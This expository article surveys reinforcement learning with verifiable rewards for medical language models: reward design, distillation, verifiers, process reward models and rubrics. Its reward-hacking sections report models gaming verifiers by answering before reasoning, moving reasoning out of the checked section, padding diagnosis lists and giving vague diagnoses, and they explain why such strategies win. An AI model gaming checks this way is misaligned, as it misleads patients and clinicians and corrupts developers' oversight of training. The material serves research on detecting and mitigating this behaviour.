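| Med-RLVR | Qwen2.5-3B base model | 10,178 multiple choice | 1 right, 0 wrong, −1 bad format |
| AlphaMed | Llama 3.1, tuned for instructions only | MedQA and part of MedMCQA | 1 right, 0 otherwise |
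| MedCalc-Env | Qwen2.5 | 10,000 generated calculations | 1 if correct, within 1% for formulas; 0 otherwise |
| InfiMed2 | Own 4B model after medical SFT | 21,529, mostly with images | 9 parts accuracy, 1 part format |

The 1:9 weighting of format to answer in InfiMed2 is meant to keep training focused on the answer. With GRPO's scaling, it would do so only when a group contains both right and wrong answers, because a right answer then earns more than a correct format. If all eight responses are wrong and one also breaks the format, seven receive a reward of 0.1 and one receives 0. Dividing by the small standard deviation turns these into advantages of +0.38 and −2.65, the same as if seven answers had been right and one wrong. *MedCEG* (2025) splits the reward further, with 0.6 for the answer, 0.3 for the reasoning and 0.1 for the format.

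In Zhu and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning raised the average score on five image benchmarks from 64.8% to 66.7%. The training questions included material from the sources of two of the benchmarks, where scores rose by 2.8 and 0.7 points. On the other three, scores rose by 1.3, 1.4 and 3.6 points. The average gain was therefore no smaller on the unfamiliar benchmarks, though most of the gains there were modest.

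*GMAI-VL-R1* (2025) reports a similar pattern for an earlier model for medical images. Reinforcement learning improved the model's accuracy on two general exams with images, by 2.0 points on MMMU and 5.6 on the harder MMMU-Pro. SFT worked well mainly on data similar to its training set.

Liu and colleagues report larger gains for AlphaMed on benchmarks outside the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 58.7% to 66.7% on the medical part of MMLU-Pro and from 13.0% to 22.1% on MedXpertQA, where HuatuoGPT-o1 of the same size scored 16.8%. The 70-billion-parameter model rose from 21.3% to 32.6% on MedXpertQA. Some of these gains probably come from reasoning before answering.

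A developer can generate any number of new calculation questions. In *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env*, a program picks a formula or points-based score, draws random patient values, computes the answer and writes the question. Some prompts include the formula or scoring rule, while others require the model to recall it. The training algorithm, DAPO, is a variant of GRPO that discards any group of responses that all get the same reward.

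A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 25.4% to 40.8% on test questions from the same generator as its training questions. The evidence that such gains carry over to other benchmarks is much weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model went from 9.7% to 11.5% on MedCalc-Bench, about 19 more questions out of 1,047, which could be chance. It also improved from 16.7% to 20.0% on a 30-problem maths contest, which is one extra problem. Its training set also included 17,000 maths questions, so even a real gain would not show that the medical questions caused it.

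### Copying a stronger model instead

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is distillation, in which a student model learns by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger teacher model's reasoning. Distillation takes less computing and doesn't depend on the student finding right answers by itself. But the student can pick up the teacher's medical errors, and the method requires a good teacher that has already been trained.

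Thapa and colleagues compared three sets of distilled reasoning on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. For each set they trained one copy on the questions and answers alone and another on the full reasoning:

| Training set | Teacher | Average after SFT on answers only | Average after SFT with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1's SFT examples | GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.9% |
| MedReason | GPT-4o | 51.6% | 50.4% |
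| m23k | DeepSeek-R1 | 47.8% | 56.1% |

Distilling GPT-4o's reasoning made little difference, while distilling DeepSeek-R1's added 8.3 points. DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought are much longer, and it learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), so distilling from it passes on the results of DeepSeek's RLVR.

Thapa and colleagues took the model trained on m23k with SFT and applied GRPO with 7,627 difficult questions, which raised its average score from 56.1% to 58.8%. Reinforcement learning alone, on both sets of questions, reached only 54.3%.

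That fits fairly well with the results of Liu and colleagues, though the two may seem to conflict because Liu and colleagues got their best results without distilled reasoning. Even the 54.3% is higher than HuatuoGPT-o1's 52.9% in the same tests, which agrees with their finding that plain reinforcement can beat SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning followed by PPO. Starting with reasoning from a stronger teacher works better than either. The model trained only by reinforcement may also have been held back by the many difficult questions in its training set, since an untrained model gets few useful groups from such questions.

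### Does reinforcement teach reasoning?

Zhang et al. and Liu et al. both say that medical reasoning emerges in their models during training. Another explanation is that the model could already reason correctly some of the time, and reinforcement only makes it do so more often. A patient who asks one question benefits either way. But if the second explanation is correct, more reinforcement will not help where the model lacks the medical knowledge.

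One way to tell them apart is to compare single-attempt accuracy with pass@*K*, the share of questions that the model gets right at least once in *K* attempts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards. Its single-attempt accuracy triples, but its chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises only from 94% to almost 100%, because the model could already produce the right answer before training.

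*When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (2026) compared single-attempt accuracy with pass@*K*, the share of questions answered correctly at least once in *K* attempts, for models that classify medical images. Before reinforcement learning, single-attempt accuracy was often far below pass@*K*. Reinforcement learning mainly closed that gap, and it helped little when the model rarely found the right answer in any attempt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on medical data increased the range of questions the model could answer at all. The paper recommends measuring pass@*K* first, using SFT where it is low, and then applying reinforcement learning.

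A result from Liu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained a model only on questions it had already answered correctly in all five attempts, and it still beat HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpertQA. Such questions can hardly have taught it much new medicine, but they may have taught it to reason consistently and finish with a clear answer. Liu and colleagues take the result as a warning that high benchmark scores may not show genuine reasoning.

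The best evidence for a change in reasoning comes from a test in which Thapa and colleagues began each of the model's responses with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. With SFT on Chen and colleagues' examples, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 32.6%. With reinforcement learning, HuatuoGPT-o1's accuracy fell only from 52.9% to 45.2%. Reinforcement learning appeared to add one point in an ordinary test, but it added almost 13 when the model had to recover from a mistake.

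Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also provide this benefit. Thapa and colleagues added misleading starts to about a quarter of the m23k examples, and after SFT alone the model's score fell only from 56.6% to 53.8%. The skill seems to depend on practice at abandoning a wrong answer, which reinforcement provides whenever the model switches from a wrong answer to the right one and earns the reward.

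Attempts to separate knowledge from reasoning have had mixed results. Thapa and colleagues trained a classifier to separate questions that mainly need recall from those that mainly need reasoning, and found that only 32.8% of questions in the 11 benchmarks mainly need reasoning. The classifier agreed with expert labels 81% of the time. A classifier that used only question length agreed 72% of the time, so the division partly reflects length.

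On this measure, reinforcement learning improved HuatuoGPT-o1 by 2.7 points on reasoning questions and 0.3 on recall, as one would expect if it taught reasoning. The model trained on m23k instead gained more on recall (3.1 points) than on reasoning (1.9). Using reasoning questions, recall questions or a random mix for reinforcement learning also made little difference, with average scores of 58.8%, 58.2% and 58.1% respectively.

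*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) used GPT-4o to split each chain of thought into steps and check the medical claims against textbooks. The knowledge index is the share of steps with correct claims. Information gain measures how much each step reduces another model's uncertainty about the right answer. The study trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on Chen and colleagues' data.

Reinforcement alone raised the base model's knowledge index from 49.7 to 60.2, and SFT alone raised it to 63.4. The study's explanation is that reinforcement adds few new facts but steers the model away from reasoning that contains errors. In its example, a patient loses hearing after chemotherapy. Both models link some of these drugs to hearing damage, but the SFT model picks carboplatin and gives the wrong mechanism for it, while the model with added reinforcement correctly picks cisplatin.

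The average results are less clear than this example. When reinforcement learning followed supervised fine-tuning (SFT), average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 52.8% to 60.0%, but the knowledge index rose only from 63.4 to 64.2 and information gain did not change. On PubMedQA, accuracy rose by 7 points while the knowledge index fell by 5. Most of the improvement in accuracy therefore came from something neither measure detects, though GPT-4o's mistakes as a checker may hide some of the improvement.

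In the same study, reinforcement after medical SFT lowered one Qwen model's average from 38.1% to 31.5%, even though the model had already learned maths and code reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model use what it already knows more reliably, including by abandoning a wrong answer, and that this improvement carries over to new exams. There is little evidence that it teaches the model medical facts it lacks. *Med-R³* addresses this limit by training the model to search for medical information as well as to reason with it.

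A stronger test would compare pass@*K* before and after reinforcement learning on free-form medical questions. Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable because eight blind guesses will usually include the right letter. The test would also need a verifier that very rarely accepts a wrong answer.

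## How models earn the reward without better medicine

RLVR reinforces whatever responses the verifier accepts, even if the medicine in them is no better. Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose. It does not require intent, because training makes a shortcut more common if responses that take it are more likely to pass the verifier. Medical models have learned to state an answer before any reasoning, to pad lists of diagnoses with rare diseases, and to give diagnoses too vague to be wrong.

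### Six stages in Med-RLVR

Zhang and colleagues read their model's responses as training went on and described six stages. They prompted the model to put its reasoning in one marked section and the option letter in another.

| Stage | What the model did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format failure | Answered briefly, without the marked sections | Recommended supportive care in an ordinary paragraph |
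| 2. Wordy formatting | Used the sections but wrote at length | Restated the findings of a man with failing kidneys, then started on the options one by one |
| 3. Concise structure | Reasoned briefly about each option | Recommended clopidogrel for a man with chest pain and dismissed the other four drugs in a sentence each |
| 4. Answer first | Named the answer at the start of the reasoning | Wrote a single sentence of reasoning for a man with itchy eyes, naming ketotifen drops as the best treatment |
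| 5. Reasoning outside the section | Worked through the options before the marked section began | Left only "Obstruction of the cystic duct" in the reasoning section |
| 6. Partial return | Moved the reasoning back and kept it short, but still answered first on some questions | Wrote that the man with chest pain needs an antiplatelet drug and that clopidogrel is a common one |

A model writes its text in order, so an explanation that comes after the answer cannot have influenced the answer. The reasoning section in stage 4 is therefore at best a justification of an answer already given. The reward was the same either way, because the program checked only the format and the letter. Zhang and colleagues had not seen reports of this behaviour in maths or code, and they suspect it happens because the answer options leave so few possible answers.

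The model's reasoning lacked detail even before stage 4. The man with chest pain also has asthma, which is the main reason not to give him propranolol, one of the answer options. In the stage 3 example, the model wrote only that propranolol was not the best choice for him.

Zhang and colleagues tried penalising responses that gave the answer away early, but the model then revealed it in other wordings. A 7-billion-parameter model showed similar patterns. Penalising wrong letters made the behaviour more common. Zhang and colleagues suggested starting from a larger model or one that had already learned reasoning through SFT, but left both ideas for later work.

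### Penalties for the two shortcuts

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried to stop the behaviour in stages 4 and 5 with a penalty for each:

reward = *R* − 0.5 × *P*(answer) − 0.3 × *P*(structure)

*R* is 1 if the letter and format are both right, 0 if only the format is right, and −1 if both are wrong. For *P*(answer), a small language model turns the reasoning into a vector of numbers and compares it with vectors for phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, the penalty equals that similarity. *P*(structure) is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the reasoning section.

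A response with the right letter earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 if its reasoning has a similarity of 0.8 to one of the phrases, while a carefully reasoned wrong answer earns 0. A model that is right more often when it answers immediately still earns more reward by doing so.

The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 MedQA questions and tested them on 200 questions from MedQA and 200 from the health part of MMLU-Pro. A violation is a response that triggers either penalty.

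| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA violations | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 before training | 41% | 3% | 18% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2, trained without penalties | 41% | 11% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2, trained with penalties | 42% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 before training | 10% | 60% | 12% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5, trained without penalties | 34% | 23% | 19% | 45% |
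| Qwen2.5, trained with penalties | 40% | 5% | 19% | 20% |

The penalties clearly reduced violations in Qwen. In Llama, the number of violations on MedQA changed by about ten responses, and on MMLU-Pro the model trained with penalties had the most violations and the lowest accuracy. With 200 questions per test, no difference in accuracy between training with and without penalties is large enough to rule out chance.

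A lower violation rate is also weak evidence of better reasoning, because the same detector set the penalty and counted the violations. A model that had only learned to avoid the listed phrases, as happened in Med-RLVR, would score well. When Tarek and Beheshti varied the thresholds, the penalties cut violations from 13% to 2%, but almost all of the violations were long preambles. The detector found early answers in at most 1% of responses even without the penalties, so either the penalty for early answers had little to correct or the detector missed most cases.

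Other measures of the change are inconclusive. In 150 comparisons, human readers clearly preferred the penalised Llama's responses, but they were comparing them with responses from the model before any training. Two LLM judges also scored 50 responses for reward hacking, but their scores for the penalised model were uncorrelated.

### Long lists and vague diagnoses

When answers are free-form, a model can also exploit how the verifier matches them to the reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, a July 2026 study by Hua, Hu and colleagues, found two ways to do this in pathology, the diagnosis of disease from tissue samples. Their model reads a case, lists up to ten possible diagnoses, requests further tests and gives a final diagnosis after receiving the results. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, compares the diagnoses with the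 one in the case report.

During training, models began to add rare diseases to every list of diagnoses. If any match earns the full reward, these extra guesses never lower the reward and occasionally raise it. Some were impossible for the patient's sex. The models also gave broad diagnoses that fit many diseases, and the judge tended to accept them.

To discourage long lists, Hua and colleagues made the reward depend on where the correct diagnosis appears. If it is in position *i* of a list of *n*, the reward is:

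*R* = e^(−*i*/*τ*) / Σⱼ e^(−*j*/*τ*), with *j* running from 1 to *n*

A list without the correct diagnosis earns 0. The setting *τ* controls how steeply the reward falls with position. Hua and colleagues set *τ* to 0.8 for the first list, when the model has little information, and to 1.5 once it has test results.

| Length of list | Position of the correct diagnosis | Reward at *τ* = 0.8 | Reward at *τ* = 1.5 | Reward if any match earns 1 |
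|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1 |

A lucky match in tenth place now earns almost nothing. But at *τ* = 0.8, seven extra diagnoses after a correct first one lower the reward by only 0.02, so the formula mostly rewards good ordering and does little to shorten the list.

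GRPO's scaling may further weaken the penalty for a low-ranked match, as with InfiMed2's format reward. The model wrote four responses per case. If only one response matches, in tenth place, and the rest of the reward is equal across all four, that response gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if its match had earned a reward of 1.

To detect vague answers, the study used the wrong diagnoses that the original pathologists had considered. Suppose a patient has one type of lymphoma and the pathologists had also considered three others. The answer "lymphoma" fits all four, so the judge should reject it as too vague. The judge also checks for diagnoses that contradict the case, such as testicular cancer when the true diagnosis is ovarian cancer. A response with either fault loses 0.3 and any reward for a correct diagnosis elsewhere in the list. But only 384 of the 959 training cases listed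 alternatives, so the vagueness test could not work as designed on the other 60%.

With a reward of 1 for any match, the trained model listed 9.56 diagnoses on average, close to the limit of ten. With the new formula, it listed 7.39. Although the lists were shorter, the share that included the correct diagnosis rose from 62.4% to 64.8%, and the share of correct final diagnoses rose from 31.4% to 38.2%.

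Hua and colleagues used different judges for the final evaluation (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Max and GPT-5), so that the model could not score well by exploiting the judge used in training. A human expert also marked 50 cases and agreed fairly well with the judges, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 for the lists and 0.65 for the final diagnoses. On the English cases, the trained model's lists beat those of the much larger Qwen2.5-32B by 25 points when Qwen2.5-Max was the judge, but by 15 when GPT-5 was. Qwen2.5-Max belongs to the same family as the training judge and may share some of its biases, though the gap between the two judges' results was much smaller on the Chinese cases.

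The evaluation was also more lenient than the training in one respect, because its prompt accepted "a close approximation" of the true diagnosis and had no test for vagueness. Some of the published responses suggest that the problem remained. For a growth on a 96-year-old woman's eyelid, the trained model listed ten diagnoses, eight of which began with "metastatic". One was metastatic lipoma, although lipomas are benign and do not spread. The true diagnosis, Kaposi sarcoma, was not on the list, and the model named it only after a test had found the virus that causes it. Training did not improve the model's general medical knowledge either, as its score on the English MedQA went from 53.5% to 52.5%.

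### Why training moves to the vague answer

An invented example shows how a verifier that looks reliable can still train a model to be vague. Suppose a model gives a specific diagnosis that is right 40% of the time. The verifier accepts every right diagnosis and 5% of the wrong ones, so a specific answer earns on average:

0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.43

The model could instead answer "an inflammatory disease". This is too vague to help a doctor choose a treatment, but the verifier accepts it 60% of the time, so the answer earns an average reward of 0.60.

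Suppose that one response in ten is vague at the start. The average reward is then 0.447. A vague response is on average 0.153 above that and a specific one 0.017 below, so training makes vague responses more probable. The same comparison holds in every later round:

| Share of vague responses | Average reward | Responses with the right specific diagnosis | Wrong or vague responses that the verifier accepts |
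|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.43 | 40% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.45 | 36% | 14% |
| 50% | 0.52 | 20% | 39% |
| 90% | 0.58 | 4% | 57% |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0% | 60% |

The developer sees the reward rise from 0.43 to 0.60, but the model stops giving useful diagnoses. Checking the verifier before training would have shown a false-accept rate of 5%, because the model was not yet giving the answers that the verifier handles badly.

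A specific answer earns more than the vague one only if it is right more than 58% of the time, so a model that can tell easy cases from hard ones might stay specific on the easy ones and give vague answers on the hard ones. An imperfect verifier could still prevent this. If it rejected a third of the vague answers it now accepts, they would earn 0.40 on average, and training would favour specific diagnoses again.

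### When training tolerates errors

Several experiments outside medicine found that models learn well from an unreliable verifier. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts the outcome from the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the difference is positive, errors slow learning but do not change the final result. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. The judge of the Polish exams accepted 85% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones, a difference of 69 points, so by this theory it would be good enough for training.

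In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested how well training tolerates incorrect rewards, using short Python tasks and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. For a random share of questions, they reversed every test verdict for the whole group of responses, making a new random draw each time a question came up. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the trained model scored within 1 point of the 89.0% it reached with correct rewards. The loss was about 2 points at 30% and much larger at 40% and above. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so a moderate loss is still possible.

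This tolerance comes from averaging. If 20% of the groups push the model the wrong way and the other 80% push it the right way, the net push is 80% − 20% = 60% of its normal strength, still in the right direction. Errors that affected single responses rather than whole groups did somewhat more harm at the same rate.

Such errors are random, so the model cannot exploit them. Plesner and colleagues say their experiment does not simulate persistent blind spots. They also replaced the program that ran the tests with a language model that predicted the results. The best score was 90.0% with correct rewards, 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier, and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter verifier. They did only one run with each verifier.

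### When training amplifies errors

An LLM judge's errors usually follow a pattern. The judges in the Polish study, for example, accepted answers with mistakes in extra content, so a model in training could produce more such answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested patterns of this kind on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer.

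When the verifier systematically rejected correct answers, this mostly slowed learning. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But a model cannot learn a topic from a verifier that rejects every correct answer on that topic.

False accepts that followed a pattern did more harm. A verifier that accepted any answer close enough to the right one was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, and learning stalled. Medical calculations are also scored with a tolerance, though the 5% in MedCalc-Bench is narrower than the 10% and 100% tested here. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more damage than accepting them on both, even though the verifier made fewer errors at the start.

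In another test, the verifier accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound reasoning and stopped improving at a middling score. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on how common the rewarded behaviour is at the start of training and whether it tends to accompany right answers. By that reasoning, vague diagnoses are dangerous to reward because they replace specific ones.

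Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer a possible reason why training tolerates reward errors in some studies and amplifies them in others. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions with a verifier that also accepted certain wrong answers. When each question had its own acceptable wrong answer, these wrong answers fell from about 13% of accepted responses to 2.5%. When all 64 questions accepted the same wrong answer, it made up 16% of accepted responses on average, though this varied from 2% to 56% between runs. With larger training steps, the shared wrong answer's share rose in all ten runs.

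The model uses the same parameters for every question, so when the verifier rejects an answer on one question, the model becomes less likely to give that answer on the others. This doesn't happen to an answer that the verifier accepts on every question. If this holds for large models, an error in the answer key for one MedQA question should do less harm than a judge that accepts "metastatic tumour" in hundreds of cases. Li and colleagues also compared two ways of removing the same number of errors from the verifier. Removing the shared error left the model 8 points more accurate than removing the scattered ones, and 38 points more accurate with larger training steps. They present the link to earlier studies as a hypothesis because their model has only about 100,000 parameters.

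The reward curve alone does not show the problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) expresses the share of correct responses as *p*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the share of responses that the verifier accepts and *q* is the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Reward rises with *p*, but correctness falls if *q* grows enough to outweigh the growth in *p*. In the vague-diagnosis example, *p* rises from 43% to 60% and *q* from 7% to 100%.

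They also prove that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the training record alone, because a correct response and an accepted error have the same reward. Detecting these errors requires outside information about which accepted answers are right. In their experiment, a small language model had to replace a string of digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to adjust the training, 95.2% were correct.

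That experiment made hacking easy because the prompts contained a wrong answer that would pass. Every check was also accurate. Checking would take much more work in medicine. If a model writes 160,000 responses and the verifier accepts 60% of them, checking a quarter of the accepted ones means reviewing 24,000 responses, which would take clinicians 400 hours at one minute each. Egashira and colleagues also tried replacing the faulty verifier with a perfect one in only one step out of ten. This largely repaired the runs that had stalled, but runs that had collapsed needed the perfect verifier every second step.

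### Signs to watch during training

The most useful warning sign is a reward that rises while an independent measure does not. A developer can set aside a few hundred questions, save the model's answers to them at regular intervals during training, and have a second judge from another company mark them. This judge needs a stricter rule on vague answers and lists, or it may accept the same responses as the training verifier. Clinicians should also mark a sample, drawn mostly from answers the verifier accepted, because those include any that earned the reward by hacking. If the reward has risen by 15 points and the clinicians see no improvement, the developer should stop training and read the newly accepted answers.

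Shorter reasoning is another sign, though not proof, because a model may have become more concise. The developer should measure the length of the marked reasoning section and the whole response separately. In Med-RLVR, the reasoning shrank sharply in stage 4, but responses grew longer again in stage 5 because the model had moved its reasoning outside the marked section.

Lists of diagnoses need an item count because their word count can mislead. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a computer system had allowed or blocked an action. Their verifier checked whether the reasons were sufficient but ignored irrelevant ones. The verifier's score reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had begun to cite about eight reasons where three would do, but the word count of its explanations looked normal.

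A program can also count how often the model gives each diagnosis across unrelated cases. If a rare disease or a phrase such as "metastatic tumour" becomes steadily more common in the model's answers while the mix of cases stays the same, the model has probably found an answer that the verifier accepts too easily.

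## Rewarding reasoning steps, rubrics and whole consultations

A verifier that checks only the answer also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the chain of thought contains a made-up result for AFP, a blood marker for some tumours, relies on it in later steps and still reaches the right diagnosis, an immature teratoma. The researchers planted that error to test whether a verifier would detect it.

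Models also make reasoning errors unprompted, but it is unclear how often a right answer depends on one. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) reports errors in 89 of 1,008 evaluations (8.8%) across 17 models. Common errors were stopping the search for information too soon and settling on a diagnosis too early. The error rate ranged from 1.7% for the best models to 26.7% for the worst. These rates cover both right and wrong final answers, so the rate among right answers alone is probably lower.

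There is more evidence on whether answer-only training makes reasoning worse. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on MedQA with GRPO. Some versions earned reward only for the right letter and a basic format, and others for a combination that also covered the reasoning. Two language models then counted the sound and unsupported claims in each response to the MedQA test:

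| Training | Accuracy | Sound claims per response | Unsupported claims per response | Unsupported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0% | 6.38 | 0.69 | 10% |
| Answer reward | 50.4% | 6.85 | 1.21 | 15% |
| Combined reward | 52.4% | 9.28 | 1.06 | 10% |
| SFT, then answer reward | 51.1% | 11.09 | 0.81 | 7% |
| SFT, then combined reward | 53.1% | 12.95 | 0.76 | 6% |

With the answer reward alone, accuracy rose by 8 points, but the model made almost twice as many unsupported claims. It also made more of them on MedMCQA and MedXpertQA. No physician checked the counts.

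*MedAgent-R1* (2026) supports the same conclusion for a model that must ground its answers in evidence. Rewarding only the outcome raised accuracy by 9.5 points over SFT, but the reasoning became less faithful to the evidence, and a safety score rose by 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. With a reward that included faithfulness, the safety score was 13.2 points higher than with the outcome-only reward.

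This result does not hold in every study. In *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, answer-only reinforcement raised the share of reasoning steps with correct medical claims. In these studies, accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning, which can improve or worsen while accuracy rises.

### Scoring each step

A process reward covers the steps of the reasoning as well as the final answer. It usually comes from a process reward model (PRM), which takes a chain of thought and estimates the probability that each step is correct. Developers need labelled steps to train a PRM.

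The easiest way to label reasoning steps is to use the answer key. A model completes the reasoning several times from a given step, and the step's label is the share of attempts that reach the reference answer. MedS³, a medical reasoning system by Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), gets its step labels from a search of this kind.

Such a label measures how often a step leads to the right answer, not whether the step is true. In the question about the pregnant woman with a bladder infection, suppose a model correctly reasons in one step that the absence of fever makes a kidney infection unlikely. If six of eight attempts continuing from that step choose nitrofurantoin, the step gets a label of 0.75. If the model wrongly claims in another step that nitrofurantoin is ideal because it also treats kidney infections well, and all eight attempts then choose nitrofurantoin, that step gets a label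 of 1.

Human labels avoid this problem but take expert time. For MedPRMBench, Zheng and colleagues started from seven medical question sets and had language models insert 14 types of error into sound reasoning, such as deleting a safety check, changing a number or ignoring something about the patient. Then 86 physicians from large Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. The dataset has 13,370 questions, each with a sound reasoning chain and a corrupted one. The corrupted chains have 9.6 steps on average, of which 3.3 are wrong.

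A second physician independently labelled the corrupted chains for 1,000 candidate questions. The two physicians agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps (Cohen's kappa 0.69), compared with about 51% expected by chance. They disagreed on roughly 880 steps even though the errors were deliberate, and natural errors may be subtler. The researchers also accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped 1,600 candidates that failed this test. This probably removed some cases in which the physician was right and the models were wrong.

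Zheng and colleagues score a checker by averaging two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising right ones. An F1 score combines the share of actual cases that a checker finds with the share of its findings that are correct. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, shows why both scores matter. It caught 85.7% of the wrong steps but accepted only 15.9% of the right ones, so using it as a reward would penalise most steps, right or wrong. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 75.4%, of the 20 models that the researchers prompted to act as checkers.

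An 8-billion-parameter PRM trained on the dataset reached 86.6%. It caught 75.7% of wrong steps, accepted 95.2% of the right steps in corrupted chains, and wrongly flagged only 2.0% of sound chains. It outperformed GPT-5.4 partly because it was trained on errors produced by the same procedure as those in the test questions.

The PRM's weak points matter more for patients than its average performance. It caught 97.5% of wrong numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites, such as a test that should come before a treatment. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because the checker has to know that the missing step belonged in the chain. If this PRM supplied the reward, a model could learn to leave out safety checks and prerequisites, because the PRM often fails to notice when they are missing.

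The PRM scores were also of little help in choosing the right answer. The researchers sampled 64 chains per question and compared three ways of choosing an answer. Weighting each chain's vote by its score improved on a majority vote by 0.24 to 1.10 points. Taking the highest-scoring chain's answer did worse than the majority vote in five of six tests.

### A verifier that looks things up

A PRM judges each step using only what it learned in training, so it can repeat the mistakes of the model it is scoring. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Med-TIV, a verifier that can search a medical library while it checks the reasoning. Med-TIV comments on the reasoning, writes a search query and reads the documents, repeating these steps until it can determine whether the reasoning contains an error.

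The developers trained the verifier by reinforcement learning. It received a reward if its verdict on the whole chain matched the label and its output had the right format, so training required no step labels. Before each of two training rounds, the verifier judged every candidate chain eight times. The developers kept only the chains on which its rewards varied, since the others would have provided no training signal.

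They tested the verifier by having a 7-billion-parameter model write up to 32 reasoning chains per question, then weighting each chain's vote by the verifier's verdict. Accuracy rose by 23.5% on MedQA and 32.0% on MedXpertQA relative to the model working alone, so a MedQA score of 50% would become about 62%. Some of the gain comes from voting over many attempts, which helps even without a verifier. The test measured how often the final answer was right, not how many false steps the verifier caught. The developers used the verifier to choose among finished responses and did not train the model with it.

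### One reward for several qualities

A combined reward costs less because a program can compute it. Gu and colleagues used:

*r* = 10 × accuracy + reasoning + 0.5 × consistency

The accuracy score is 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise. The reasoning score is 1 if the response separates intuitive from analytical thinking and puts its conclusion in a marked section, and 1.5 if the conclusion also refers back to the analysis. The consistency score is the share of the text that is on task, which discourages the model from drifting into another language. The maximum is 12.

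The program checks only the layout and cross-references of the reasoning, although the aim was for the reasoning to be faithful and complete. The chain with the invented AFP result could earn all 12 points if it had the required sections and cited that result in its conclusion.

The combined reward still did better than the answer reward. Without SFT, accuracy was 2 to 5 points higher on the three benchmarks, and unsupported claims on MedQA fell from 1.21 to 1.06 per response, which was still more than before training. When the model first learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, unsupported claims fell further, to 0.81, even with the plain answer reward. Gu and colleagues describe the training as unstable without this first stage.

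### How a rubric produces a score

Many useful responses have no single reference answer. For example, a parent who writes "My baby has a fever" needs advice, and that advice can be good or bad in several ways. A rubric lists criteria for such a response, each with positive points for something the response should do or negative points for something it should avoid.

OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known medical example. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries. HealthBench Professional, published in 2026, uses real chats by clinicians. The recommended grader is GPT-4.1 for HealthBench and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional, according to *When Rubrics Fail* (2026). In that paper's tests, the grader judged each criterion in a separate call.

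The usual score adds the points for every criterion that applies, divides by the total of the positive points, and sets any negative result to 0. An invented rubric for the baby with a fever shows how this works:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | +10 |
| Explains how to take the temperature | +4 |
| Recommends regular feeds | +3 |
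| Recommends light clothing | +3 |
| Gives a medicine dose without asking the baby's age or weight | −8 |

Suppose a model explains how to take the temperature, recommends regular feeds and light clothing, and gives a dose of paracetamol without asking the child's age. It earns 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 points and loses 8, for a score of 2/20 = 0.10. Without the dose, it would score 10/20 = 0.50, despite leaving out urgent care. A one-line response with only the urgent-care warning, which could save a young baby's life, would also score 0.50.

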